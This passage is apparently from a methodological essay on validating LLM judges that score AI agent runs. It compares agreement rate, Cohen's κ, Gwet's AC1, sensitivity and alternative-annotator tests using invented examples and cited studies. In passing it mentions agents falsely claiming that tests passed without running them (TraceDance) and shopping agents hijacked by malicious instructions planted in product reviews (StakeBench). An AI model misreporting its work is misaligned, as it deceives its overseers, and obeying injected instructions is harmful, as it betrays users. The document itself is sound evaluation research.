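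Chong and colleagues let annotators call a subgoal "ambiguous" and then counted every ambiguous case as agreement with the judge. This affects the figures as if annotators had deferred to the judge whenever they were unsure. Chong and colleagues report eight values of κ, between 0.60 and 0.94, each from 27 to 42 subgoals, but they don't report how many cases were ambiguous. With samples that small, a handful of ambiguous cases would noticeably raise κ, so the values are best read as upper limits.

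### Errors in the reference labels

Even experts mislabel some runs. Rosset and colleagues had one expert re-check 30 of the labels that Lù and colleagues had collected for AgentRewardBench. The original annotators had called all 30 runs successful, and the expert disagreed on eight. In one of the eight, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured with a phone screenshot. Rosset and colleagues drew the 30 at random from successful runs that they considered high in quality and in which the agent stopped by itself before it ran out of steps. The agent stopped by itself in 595 of the benchmark's 1,302 runs, and the original annotators had called 312 of those successful.

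One expert re-checked 30 runs that had been labelled successful and rejected 8 of the labels, or 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 44%. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of failed runs that were labelled successful. The figure doesn't apply to the failure labels, which nobody re-checked, or to the whole dataset. Some of the eight rejections may also reflect a stricter standard, since the expert used the new paper's guidelines. Still, the finding is a reason to treat published labels as measurements that contain error.

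Whether label errors make a scorer look worse or better depends on whether the scorer makes the same ones. Suppose for a moment that the truth about the 300 invented runs is known and that the judge's 18 errors are errors against that truth. Let j be the share of runs on which the judge is wrong, h the share on which the human label is wrong, and b the share on which both are wrong. With only two possible labels, a judge and a person who are both wrong agree with each other. So

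measured agreement = 1 − j − h + 2b

The judge is wrong on 6% of runs. If the human labels are wrong on 5% and the two kinds of error are independent, both are wrong on 0.3% of runs (0.06 × 0.05), and measured agreement is 89.6%, below the judge's true accuracy of 94%. If the judge is instead wrong on every run where the human labels are wrong, both are wrong on 5% of runs and measured agreement is 99%. Measured agreement equals the judge's true accuracy when the judge shares half of the human errors. When it shares more than half, the bad labels make the judge look more accurate than it is.

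If the judge and the annotators make independent errors, their agreement rate is a conservative estimate of the judge's accuracy, and a team that has blinded its annotators can reasonably say so. However, blinding only prevents the shared errors that arise when annotators see the judge's verdict. The judge and annotators can still share errors if they rely on the same incomplete transcript or the same faulty rubric.

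Independent errors lower measured sensitivity much more when unsafe runs are rare. If annotators mislabel 5% of both kinds of run, they label 13 or 14 of the 270 safe runs unsafe and one or two of the 30 unsafe runs safe. About 42 runs are then labeled unsafe, and a third of them are actually safe. The judge correctly marks nearly all of those as safe, but each one counts as a miss. Its measured sensitivity falls from 70% to 49%, while its specificity hardly changes.

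### Runs with more than one defensible label

For some runs, careful annotators who have seen all the evidence still give different labels because the question has no single correct answer. This is called rating indeterminacy. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to book a table through one website, Resy, but books it through another, OpenTable, which would satisfy some users but not others.

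Their solution was to make rules. Annotators should go by the user's main intention, forgive small differences such as rounding $5.95 to $6, and not forgive unrequested purchases such as a warranty. Rules like these make labels more consistent, and a benchmark needs some. But the rules are choices, and another team could defensibly choose differently. In the invented study, 22 runs are clearly unsafe and 20 are close calls, of which the annotators labelled eight unsafe. If either label is defensible for all 20, the same agent has an unsafe rate of 7% under a lenient rule and 14% under a strict one.

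Indeterminacy can also lower the scorer's measured agreement with the human labels. Suppose qualified people would split evenly on each of the 20 runs. Each reference label is then a matter of chance, so any scorer, however good, will match about ten of them. The other ten would count as errors and lower its agreement rate by about three percentage points.

Alternatively, a study can let annotators mark every label they consider defensible and count the judge as wrong only if its verdict is not among them. This differs from giving the judge credit whenever a run is marked "ambiguous", because annotators may use that word either when both answers are acceptable or when the transcript does not show, for example, whether a refund went through. In the second case there is a correct answer, and the judge may have got it wrong. Separate boxes on the form for "both defensible" and "cannot tell from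 this evidence" distinguish the two cases.

### How many people per run

Adding annotators helps correct individual mistakes. If three people each mislabel 5% of runs independently, the majority label is wrong on only 0.7%. Adding annotators helps much less when they share a blind spot and make the same mistakes. It also can't produce a correct label for an indeterminate run, though it can show that people disagree about it.

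Three annotators are often too few to tell mistakes from real disagreement. When opinion on a run is evenly divided, three annotators will still agree unanimously one time in four, and five will do so about 6% of the time. The 16 split votes in MM-ToolSandBox could come from three experts who each made independent mistakes on about 6% of runs, in which case the majority label is wrong on about one run in 100. They could also come from about 21 runs on which experts are evenly divided, five of which happened to get unanimous votes. The judge's 14 disagreements would mean different things in the two cases, and three verdicts per run aren't enough to tell which case applies.

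With a fixed labelling budget, collecting more labels per run means labelling fewer runs. Suppose the invented team can pay for 300 labels, and its annotators make independent mistakes on 5% of runs. With one label on each of 300 runs, measured agreement will be around 90%, give or take 3.5 points. With three labels on each of 100 runs, it will be around 93%, give or take 5 points. The larger sample gives a narrower interval, but one that is centred too low and usually misses the true accuracy of 94%. The smaller sample would be a poor choice for estimating sensitivity, though, because it contains only about ten unsafe runs.

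A compromise is to label all 300 runs once, then get two more labels for each run the first annotator called unsafe. That is about 42 runs, or 84 extra labels. Voting among the three labels removes most of the false "unsafe" labels and raises the scorer's measured sensitivity from 49% to about 67%, close to the true 70%. The choice of runs to relabel depends only on the first human label, so this procedure doesn't favour the scorer the way rechecking only its disagreements with the annotator does.

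## What each agreement statistic measures

The invented team now has a human label and a judge verdict for each of its 300 runs, and it wants one number for how well they match. The agreement rate is 94%, Cohen's κ is 0.67, and Gwet's AC1, a newer statistic, is 0.93. All three are calculated from the same four cells, but they differ in how much of the agreement is attributed to chance.

### Correcting for chance

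Two raters who label runs without looking at them will still agree on some. If each calls 10% of runs unsafe at random, both will say "unsafe" on 1% of runs (0.10 × 0.10) and both will say "safe" on 81% (0.90 × 0.90), so they will agree on 82% by luck. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who introduced κ in 1960, subtracted that share and asked how much of the remaining room the raters had filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

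= (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than luck would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

The statistician Kilem Gwet published AC1 in 2008. It uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance. Cohen's calculation treats every record as one on which the raters might have been guessing. Gwet assumed that raters guess only on records they find hard, and that such records are scarce when nearly all labels are the same. For yes-or-no labels, let π be the average of the two raters' shares of "unsafe" labels. Chance agreement is then

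2 × π × (1 − π) = 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18

and

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.93

So κ puts 82 percentage points of agreement down to luck, and AC1 only 18.

### A scorer that calls everything safe

Suppose the team replaces its judge with a program that returns "safe" for every run. The program catches no unsafe runs, but it agrees with people on the 270 safe ones, so its agreement rate is 90%, only four points below the judge's.

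If a program labels every case "safe" and people label 90% of cases "safe", they agree on 90% of cases. For κ, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. For AC1, π is the average of the two "unsafe" rates, or 5%, which makes chance agreement 9.5% and AC1 (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89. AC1 can therefore be high even when the program ignores its input.

κ is clearly the better guide here. But it falls to 0 whenever one rater uses a single label and the other uses both, and that can happen to careful raters too. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, describe software that answers questions by looking up passages in a document, together with an LLM judge that scores the answers. Two people labelled the same items as the judge. For questions about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, they decided whether the retrieved passages supported each of 30 statements. One annotator accepted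 all 30 and the other accepted 29. They agreed on 96.7% of the statements, with an AC1 of 0.97 and a κ of 0.

κ would have been 1 if the first annotator had also rejected the statement that the second rejected, and undefined (zero divided by zero) if the second had accepted it. κ reveals little about these two annotators when one label can change it this much. No statistic could show much about whether they recognise unsupported statements, because at most one of the 30 was unsupported.

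### The dispute over κ

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti's 1990 paper *High agreement but low kappa* described how, when one label dominates, two raters can match on nearly every record and still receive a κ near zero. Critics of κ find this perverse. They also object that κ then depends on a handful of records, and that it changes with the mix of records even if the raters' skill stays the same. AC1 avoids the sudden drop because it stays close to the agreement rate when one label dominates.

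Defenders of κ reply that agreement on the common label is easy, and that a study of rare events should be judged on the rare events. Another result from *ragR* supports them. For a policy document on social media, the judge and the annotators decided whether the source passages supported each of 175 statements in the software's answers. Averaged over the two annotators, agreement with the judge was 93.1% and AC1 was 0.93, while κ was −0.01. These figures imply that the annotators marked an average of about 11 statements as unsupported, and that the judge missed all of these and marked only one statement, which neither annotator had marked. The annotators reached a κ of 0.62 with each other, so people could agree to some extent on which statements were unsupported.

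Rehman and colleagues describe agreement as strong to very strong on all their metrics, although they acknowledge that the judge and the annotators rarely agreed on which statements were unsupported. Their description suits a reader who wants to know whether most statements are supported, but κ is the better guide for one who wants to catch the unsupported statements.

AC1 also has a weakness, because it estimates guessing from the label frequencies without direct evidence that a rater guessed. The one-line program ignores the content of every run, but because its labels are lopsided, AC1 counts most of its agreement with people as agreement beyond chance.

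The dispute matters less when both labels are common. In *ragR*, people also judged whether each retrieved passage was useful, and both answers were common. On this question, κ ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 across three documents, and AC1 ranged from 0.64 to 0.78.

Neither statistic is quite right for a validation study, because both treat the two raters as interchangeable. The team treats the human label as the reference, and a missed unsafe run may matter far more to it than a false alarm. Suppose the judge still disagrees with people on 18 runs. If all 18 are false alarms, κ is 0.74, and if all 18 are misses, it is 0.55. The agreement rate stays at 94% and AC1 hardly moves. Sensitivity shows the difference far more clearly, at 100% in the first case and 40% in the second. If a study of a rare event can report only one chance-corrected figure, κ is the safer choice because it exposes a scorer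 that always gives the same answer. It needs to be reported with the number of positive records.

### The same judge at three prevalences

The judge in the running example catches 70% of unsafe runs and clears 96.7% of safe ones. Suppose these two rates hold while the share of unsafe runs changes, perhaps because the team moves from deliberately difficult test cases to ordinary customers:

| Prevalence of unsafe runs | 50% | 10% | 2% |
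|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| κ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| AC1 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Agreement rate of the program that always says "safe" | 50% | 90% | 98% |

The agreement rate rises steadily as unsafe runs become rarer. κ is the same at 50% and 10% prevalence, but it peaks in between, at about 0.71 near 25%. Below that peak it falls, slowly at first and then steeply, and it reaches its lowest value in the table at 2%, where the agreement rate is highest.

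Both describe real properties of the judge. At a prevalence of 2%, it is right about almost every run, but seven out of ten of its flags are wrong. The always-safe program would score higher than the judge on agreement and also on AC1 (0.98 against 0.96).

The agreement rate and κ therefore depend on both the scorer and the mix of records it scores. The same judge, with the same error rates, could have a κ of 0.67 in one paper and 0.40 in another, so a team that copies a published judge will not necessarily get the published κ.

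Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, but they would also change if the unsafe runs among ordinary customers were subtler than those in the test cases.

### Where "substantial" comes from

Papers often describe κ in words, such as "substantial agreement" for 0.67. These labels come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They offered the bands to help discuss one example, in which neurologists had classified patients for multiple sclerosis, and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

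No experiment or theorem shows that results are reliable at 0.61. The bands don't account for prevalence, so when prevalence changes, the judge in the table above drops from "substantial" to the border between "fair" and "moderate" without making any new kind of mistake. They also don't account for how serious an error is. A judge with "substantial" agreement in the running example misses nine of 30 unsafe runs, which may be acceptable for tracking a trend but not for deciding whether to release an agent.

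Authors sometimes attach similar labels to other statistics, and the label then depends on which statistic they use. On the Landis and Koch scale, the *ragR* judge's agreement on the 175 statements would be "almost perfect" by AC1 and "poor" by κ.

### Graded scores

Many judges give marks, such as 1 to 5, instead of a yes or no. Exact agreement is then too strict, since a 4 in place of a 5 is a smaller mistake than a 1. Researchers have several alternatives:

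- *Within-one agreement* is the share of records on which the two scores differ by at most one point.
- *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction.
- *Weighted κ* gives partial credit for near misses and then corrects for chance. With linear weights on a five-point scale, a one-point difference earns 0.75 of full credit and a four-point difference earns nothing.
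- *Krippendorff's α* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled together. It works with any number of raters, with gaps in the data, and with different ways of measuring the distance between scores. For yes-or-no labels it behaves much like κ, and in the running example it is also 0.67.
- *Correlation* measures whether one set of scores rises with the other. Pearson's version looks for a straight line, while Spearman's uses only the order of the scores.

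Extending the running example shows what they miss. Suppose people also score how clearly the agent explained itself in each of the 300 runs, giving 100 runs a 2, 100 a 3 and 100 a 4. A lenient judge scores every run one point too high. An erratic judge scores half the runs at each level one point too high and the other half one point too low.

| | Lenient judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% |
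| Within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted κ (linear) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Krippendorff's α (squared differences) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Average judge score minus average human score | +1.0 | 0 |
| Runs scored 4 or more (people: 100) | 200 | 100 |

The statistics in the first four rows do not distinguish the lenient judge from the erratic one, although the two need quite different treatment. Subtracting one point from each of the lenient judge's scores would make them perfect, but no such correction exists for the erratic judge. Correlation does distinguish them, but it is 1 for the lenient judge because adding a constant to every score does not affect it. The average difference shows the lenient judge's constant offset but not the erratic judge's mistakes, which cancel out.

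The bottom row matters if the team reports the share of runs that score 4 or more. The lenient judge doubles that share. The erratic judge matches the human share exactly, but the annotators gave a 3 to half of the runs it scored 4 or more.

*STATEFUL DISCOVERY* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses a threshold of this kind. Its agent explores a dataset and makes scientific claims about it. An LLM judge scores each claim from 1 to 5 for evidential support and for discovery value, meaning how much the claim adds to a simple first analysis. The main result is the number of claims that score at least 4 on both. The agent produced 64 such claims out of 261, and the closest competitor produced 52 out of 250.

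To validate the judge, two annotators with PhD-level training scored 120 claims for each metric. The judge was within one point of their average score on 91.7% of claims for discovery value and 86.4% for evidential support. The mean absolute errors were 0.62 and 0.63, respectively, and the Spearman correlations were 0.78 and 0.69.

These results show that the judge broadly orders claims as people do. They are much weaker evidence about the count of 64. If people score a claim 3 and the judge scores it 4, the scores agree within one point, but only the judge's score counts the claim as high quality. A mean absolute error of about 0.6 could come from a judge that nearly always scores too high, which would inflate the count, or from errors in both directions, which might mostly cancel. The paper doesn't report the average signed difference, which would help distinguish these cases. A two-by-two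 table of how many claims people and the judge each placed above and below the threshold would help more.

The correlations also depend on which claims people scored. Chen and colleagues sampled claims from across the range of the judge's own scores, presumably to include weak claims as well as strong ones. For errors of the same size, a wider spread of scores gives a higher correlation, so correlation depends on spread much as κ depends on prevalence. If people had given the invented runs only 3s and 4s, in equal numbers, the erratic judge's correlation would have been 0.45 instead of 0.63, with the same one-point errors.

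Weighted κ, like unweighted κ, can be low despite high agreement when most items get the same label. *ragR* rates each answer's relevance to the question on a three-level scale. On two of the three documents, both annotators gave all 30 answers the top score. The judge matched them exactly on 90% of answers for one document and 80% for the other, but weighted κ was 0 for both.

### Two meanings of metric-level agreement

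In a paper, agreement "at the metric level" can mean record-by-record agreement between the judge and people, reported separately for each metric. It can also mean agreement between the judge's and people's averages for each metric over all records. The second is a much weaker test, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the averages.

In the running example, both averages are 10%, and the judge and people disagree on 18 runs. If the judge instead missed all 30 unsafe runs and flagged 30 safe ones, both averages would still be 10%, but the agreement rate would fall to 80% and κ to −0.11.

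An LLM judge can be close to human graders on average but far off on individual records. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to grade written solutions to German law problems out of 100. On 45 solutions that three reviewers had each graded blind, the judge's average was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, but its grades for individual solutions were off by 10.8 points on average. With the pass mark at 50 points, κ for pass or fail was 0.60. This judge could reasonably be used to estimate the average grade of a large batch, at least for similar solutions, but it might fail a student whose solution deserves 55.

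Correlations between averages are even harder to interpret. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), three annotators used twelve metrics to score 242 retail and telecom conversations with voice agents. To describe the annotators' consistency, Singh and colleagues averaged each annotator's scores for every combination of nine metrics, two industries and three agent versions, giving 54 averages per annotator. The first annotator's averages correlated at 0.975 with the third's and 0.903 with the second's.

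Both figures compare human annotators with each other, so they are not evidence about the LLM judges. Singh and colleagues point out that the figures also don't show that the annotators agreed about any particular conversation. They also note that the third annotator's retail averages are identical for all three versions of the agent, which inflates the 0.975.

The correlations are high largely because some metrics typically score much higher than others. The annotators' averages are mostly around 0.8 for turn efficiency and around 0.2 for user experience. Two people who scored different conversations could produce the same pattern. The correlation can also stay high when the two annotators' averages for the same agent and metric are far apart. For one version of the retail agent, the first annotator's average for reaching the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors was 0.197 and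 the second's was 0.652.

The paper similarly compares the judges with the first annotator by correlating their averages on ten metrics. For retail, GPT-4.1 reaches a correlation of 0.91. Nine of the ten averages lie between 0 and 1, but the tenth, the number of turns needed to recover from an error, is about 2. An outlier like this can dominate a correlation, and without it the correlation calculated from the published averages is 0.70.

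Averages can still reveal failure. For telecom, the first annotator's average score for the safety of irreversible actions was 0.99 and GPT-4.1's was 0.20, so the two cannot have agreed on most conversations. Close averages don't establish agreement, however, because they are compatible with almost any amount of disagreement about individual records.

### Pooling metrics

Some studies report a single agreement figure for all metrics combined. The simplest problem with this is that high agreement on most metrics can hide poor agreement on another. Suppose the team's judge checks nine formatting details, such as whether the agent gave an order number, and agrees with people on 99% of runs for each. For unsafe actions, however, it flags 10% of runs at random, which gives 82% agreement. Average agreement across all ten metrics is still 97%.

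κ does not protect against this, and pooling can even create a high κ out of nothing. Take two metrics on the same 300 runs: unsafe action, which people find in 10% of runs, and a polite greeting, which they find in 90%. A scorer that never reads the runs assigns "yes" by lottery, at a rate of 10% for the first metric and 90% for the second. It agrees with people on 82% of runs for each metric, exactly what chance predicts, so both κs are 0. Now put the 600 judgments in one table. People say "yes" to half of them and so does the scorer, which makes chance agreement 50%:

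κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

The scorer uses only the fact that greetings are common and unsafe actions are rare. This information makes it look skilled in the pooled table, even though it is useless within any single metric. The high correlations over 54 averages arise in much the same way.

Pooling across agents or task types has the same effect if the share of positive records differs between them. A pooled figure is informative about a single metric only if the study also reports that metric separately.

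### What a large sample does not repair

More labels do not solve these problems. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a test of shopping agents that encounter malicious instructions, for example in product reviews. For each run, a GPT-5 judge decides whether the attack succeeded, whether the user's own task went wrong, and whether the agent behaved irregularly, for instance by repeating actions in a loop. The last two can differ because an agent can fail a task without behaving irregularly.

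The validation study is far larger than most. Annotators labelled a random half of the 3,168 runs without knowing which agent produced them, and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge matched their labels on 90.66% of runs for attack success, 89.74% for task deviation and 87.88% for irregular behaviour. Wang and colleagues call this agreement consistently high, but do not report κ, sensitivity or a confusion table.

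The judge marked attacks as successful in about 66% of all runs and behaviour as irregular in about 10.5%. If people's labels had the same frequencies, κ would be about 0.79 for attack success and 0.35 for irregular behaviour, even though the judge's raw agreement with people differs by less than three points between the two. Under the same assumption, a program that called every run regular would match people on 89.5% of runs, more often than the judge did.

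People may have found more or fewer irregular runs than the judge, and the paper does not give their total. Even so, the published figures put a limit on the judge's sensitivity. An agreement of 87.88% on 1,584 runs means 192 disagreements. The judge should have called about 166 of the sampled runs irregular, given its rate over all runs. Let f be the number of those that people called regular. Then

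irregular runs caught: 166 − f

irregular runs missed: 192 − f

The misses outnumber the catches by about 26 for any value of f. The judge's sensitivity to irregular behaviour is at most 166 / (166 + 192), or 46%, so it missed more than half of the irregular runs that people found. The count of 166 is an estimate, but the sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no metric. When the share of disagreements exceeds the share of records that the scorer calls positive, the scorer has missed more than half of the positives. Most papers publish both numbers, so readers can check this themselves. The check gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, which in StakeBench could be far below 46%. Labelling the other half of the runs would have made the 87.88% more precise but would not have revealed the sensitivity. The four counts from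 the runs already labelled would have given it directly.

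## Comparing the scorer with a second human annotator

A κ of 0.67 is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have been. On some tasks two careful people almost never disagree, and on others they disagree on a fifth of the records. Many validation studies therefore have at least two people label the same records and use their agreement as a benchmark for the judge. The argument is that the judge can replace one of the people if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other.

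That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. People agree with each other well enough for matching them to mean something.
2. Both agreement figures come from the same kind of comparison.
3. The judge's disagreements with people do no more harm than people's disagreements with each other.
4. The judge will take over the work of one annotator, not of a whole group.

### When people barely agree

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build tests from logs of real agent sessions. They cut a session just before the agent did something undesirable, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them, and ask another model for the next turn. Three LLM judges score that turn from 0 to 5, and it passes if the average score is at least 4. For validation, two people scored each of 84 responses without seeing the judges' scores or the model's name. The panel agreed with the annotators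 on 81.0% of pass-or-fail verdicts, the same rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. κ was 0.40 between the panel and the annotators, and 0.31 between annotators. Min and colleagues take this as support for the automated grading.

This was a low bar, however, because people passed only 16.7% of the responses. As Min and colleagues point out, failing every response would have matched them 83.3% of the time. The published rates imply that 22 of the 84 responses got a pass from at least one annotator, but only six got a pass from both. The two agreement rates are the same, but the panel's κ is higher because the panel passed more responses than people did, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

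The panel still did no worse than a second annotator. It passed 60.7% of the responses that a given annotator passed, while the other annotator passed 42.9% of them, and its passes were about as precise. But the annotators agreed so little about which responses deserve to pass that matching one of them is weak evidence that the pass rates are right. A clearer rubric might help more than a better judge, since the rubric problem annotators flagged most often was an unclear boundary between adjacent scores.

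### One person is noisier than a consensus

Studies often compare the judge with the annotators' consensus label but compare the annotators with each other in pairs. Suppose three annotators each mislabel 10% of runs, independently. Any two of them will agree on 82% of runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their majority label is wrong on only 2.8% of runs, so a judge as accurate as one annotator will match it on about 88%. The judge appears to beat people by six points only because it was compared with a more accurate label. A judge that is wrong on 16% of runs would match the majority label on 82% and appear to equal people who are wrong on 10%.

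The bias can also go the other way. If researchers compare each annotator with a majority that includes that annotator's own vote, the annotator will match it on 91% of runs, while an equally accurate judge will match it on only 88% and seem worse. A fair comparison scores the judge and the annotator against the same labels, made by other people.

In MM-ToolSandBox, the judge matched the majority of three experts on 86 of 100 runs. Pairs of experts agreed on about 89% of runs on average, so the judge fell short of the experts even though the comparison favoured it.

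By the same arithmetic, replacing one annotator is a smaller step than replacing all of them. If a benchmark switches from the majority vote of three people, which is wrong on 2.8% of runs, to a judge as good as one of them, its error rate rises to 10%.

### Errors that point one way

Suppose a second person labels the invented team's 300 runs and disagrees with the first on 18, nine in each direction. A different judge also disagrees with the first person on 18 runs, but always by calling an unsafe run safe. Both agree with the first person equally often, but the second person's labels give an unsafe rate of 10%, the same as the first person's, while the judge's labels give 4%.

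Human annotators can be biased too, but a labelling team usually has several members, and their biases partly cancel out. An automated judge applies the same bias to every run it scores, including the thousands that nobody checks.

The judges in TraceDance were more lenient than the human annotators. The judge panel passed 19 of the 84 responses, while the annotators passed 14 on average. All three judges also gave higher average scores (2.02, 2.46 and 2.90) than people did (1.68). Min and colleagues report this leniency, which is not visible in the matching agreement rates of 81.0%.

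### When people almost always agree

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of professional tasks, such as producing a report from maps and spreadsheets. An LLM judge that can open files and run code checks each deliverable against a list of criteria. Three experts graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. The judge agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criterion verdicts, and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%.

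The judge disagreed with the experts on 3.8% of verdicts, while the experts disagreed with each other on only 0.2%, so the judge's disagreement rate was about 19 times theirs. The ratio is still six at the ends of the two confidence intervals that most favour the judge. By this comparison, the judge can't replace an expert without some loss. The paper describes the same result as 96.4% of human agreement, which makes the judge sound nearly as good as a person.

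It is still a much better scorer than the panel in TraceDance, with a κ of 0.91. The criteria are mostly factual, such as whether a computed value falls within a stated tolerance, so people rarely had reason to disagree. Whether a judge matches people therefore reveals little about how often it is right, because matching them is easier when the task is ambiguous and they often disagree with each other.

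Singh and colleagues also report the judge's errors in each direction. The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts marked as passed. Readers can use these two rates, but not the 96.2% alone, to work out how far the judge would distort a model's score.

### A narrower claim

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) use an LLM judge to score answers to 615 questions from business school cases. The judge scores each answer against a rubric taken from the instructor's solution. Three annotators who had graded in business schools wrote their own rubrics and graded answers before they saw the automated rubric or score. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues do not claim that their judge can replace a person.

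The validation statistics come from ten assignments that all three annotators judged. Automated and human scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54. Patel and colleagues write that people often gave the same answer different scores, so they don't expect the judge to match any one person. They claim only that the automated scores are "directionally consistent" with what experts think, and that this is enough to compare models, fields and years.

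This is more cautious than claiming that the judge equals a person, but ten assignments are very few even for the more cautious claim. If each assignment is treated as one data point, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. Ten assignments also can't cover the benchmark's eighteen disciplines, so they are unlikely to reveal whether the judge is, for example, strict in finance and lenient in marketing. In later stages, annotators rated 96% of the judge's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, but seeing those scores first may have influenced them.

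### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with people into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 records that all of them have labelled. The procedure has five steps:

1. *Leave one annotator out.* Set one person's labels aside and keep the others' as the reference.
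2. *Compare the judge and that person with the rest.* On each record, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the judge's label, and the share who gave the left-out person's label. Whoever has the larger share does better on that record, and equal shares are a tie.
3. *Test the difference with a margin.* Let ρ_f be the share of records on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and ρ_h the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge wins the round if a paired t-test shows that ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the judge, which may therefore be slightly worse than the person and still win.
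4. *Correct for multiple tests.* Repeat the round for every annotator, then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins.
5. *Compute the winning rate.* This is the share of annotators the judge has beaten. At 0.5 or more, the judge passes.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same 100 of the invented team's runs, and the team sets ε at 0.10. In the round that leaves Ana out, she and the judge give the same label on 88 runs, which are all ties. They differ on 12. Ben and Cleo split on two of those, which are also ties, side with Ana on six and side with the judge on four. So

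ρ_f = (100 − 6) / 100 = 0.94

ρ_h = (100 − 4) / 100 = 0.96

Ana did slightly better, with a lead of 0.02. The test asks whether that lead is convincingly below 0.10. The differences between the two have a standard deviation of 0.317 across the 100 runs, which gives

t = (0.02 − 0.10) / (0.317 / √100) = −2.52

and a p-value of about 0.007. The other rounds work the same way:

| Annotator left out | Annotator did better | Judge did better | Ties | p-value | Judge wins |
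|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 90 | 0.007 | yes |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | 86 | 0.001 | yes |
| Cleo | 6 | 0 | 94 | 0.048 | no |

Cleo's p-value is below the usual 0.05, but the correction for three tests sets stricter limits of about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 for the p-values, from smallest to largest. Cleo's is the largest and exceeds 0.027, so the judge beats only Ben and Ana, who are less reliable than Cleo. This gives the judge a winning rate of 2/3, so it passes.

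This comparison is fairer than many reported ones because the judge and the left-out person are compared with the same labels from the same people. Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six language models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

Passing depends heavily on the margin. Ana did better than the judge on more runs than the judge did better than her, so with a margin of zero the judge would have lost that round. The test also treats all errors alike. In every round, the annotator did better on the same six runs, where all three people contradicted the judge. If people call ten of the 100 runs unsafe, those six could all be unsafe runs that the judge missed. The judge would then pass with a sensitivity of at most 40%.

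A program that calls every run safe can pass the test too. Suppose the three annotators agree on every label and mark ten runs unsafe. The program fails at a margin of 0.10, but at 0.20 it beats all three annotators, each with a p-value below 0.001. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for imbalanced labels, which a team studying rare unsafe actions would need.

### AltRA-Test

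The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every record. This is impractical for many studies, especially when each record takes a long time to review. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per record, but different people can label different records.

AltRA-Test is a non-inferiority test: the judge passes if the data show it is not worse than people by more than a margin set in advance. The alternative annotator test has the same aim, but AltRA-Test measures how far Krippendorff's α falls when the judge replaces a human annotator. It draws records at random from the study, with repeats allowed, to form a new sample of the original size. For each record it draws three of the human labels, then computes α for the whole sample. It then replaces one of the three labels on each record with the judge's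 label and computes α again. This procedure is repeated many times (300 in the paper's experiments). The judge passes if α falls by less than the margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement, 1 − α. If people reach an α of 0.60, the margin is 0.04, and if they reach 0.90, it is 0.01. The test therefore allows the judge less error on clear tasks than on ambiguous ones. In simulations, the margin was wide enough that a judge that answered at random sometimes passed, but only when human α was below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human α is below 0.2.

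They tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompting method, and in 95 with the best method for each. One dataset had known correct answers. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

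Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items often suffice. In their main simulations, judges that were more accurate than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. For each model that passed with 300 items on the real datasets, they looked for the smallest number of items with which it would still have passed, and the median was 111.

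These 100 items are enough to support only the claim that the judge's label can replace one typical annotator's label, on records like these, without lowering agreement by more than the margin. Each item needs at least three human labels, so 100 items use up the invented team's whole budget of 300 labels. The simulations used tasks with four possible labels, and Omar and colleagues note that yes-or-no tasks, which are common in scoring agents, need more items. The median of 111 covers only models that passed.

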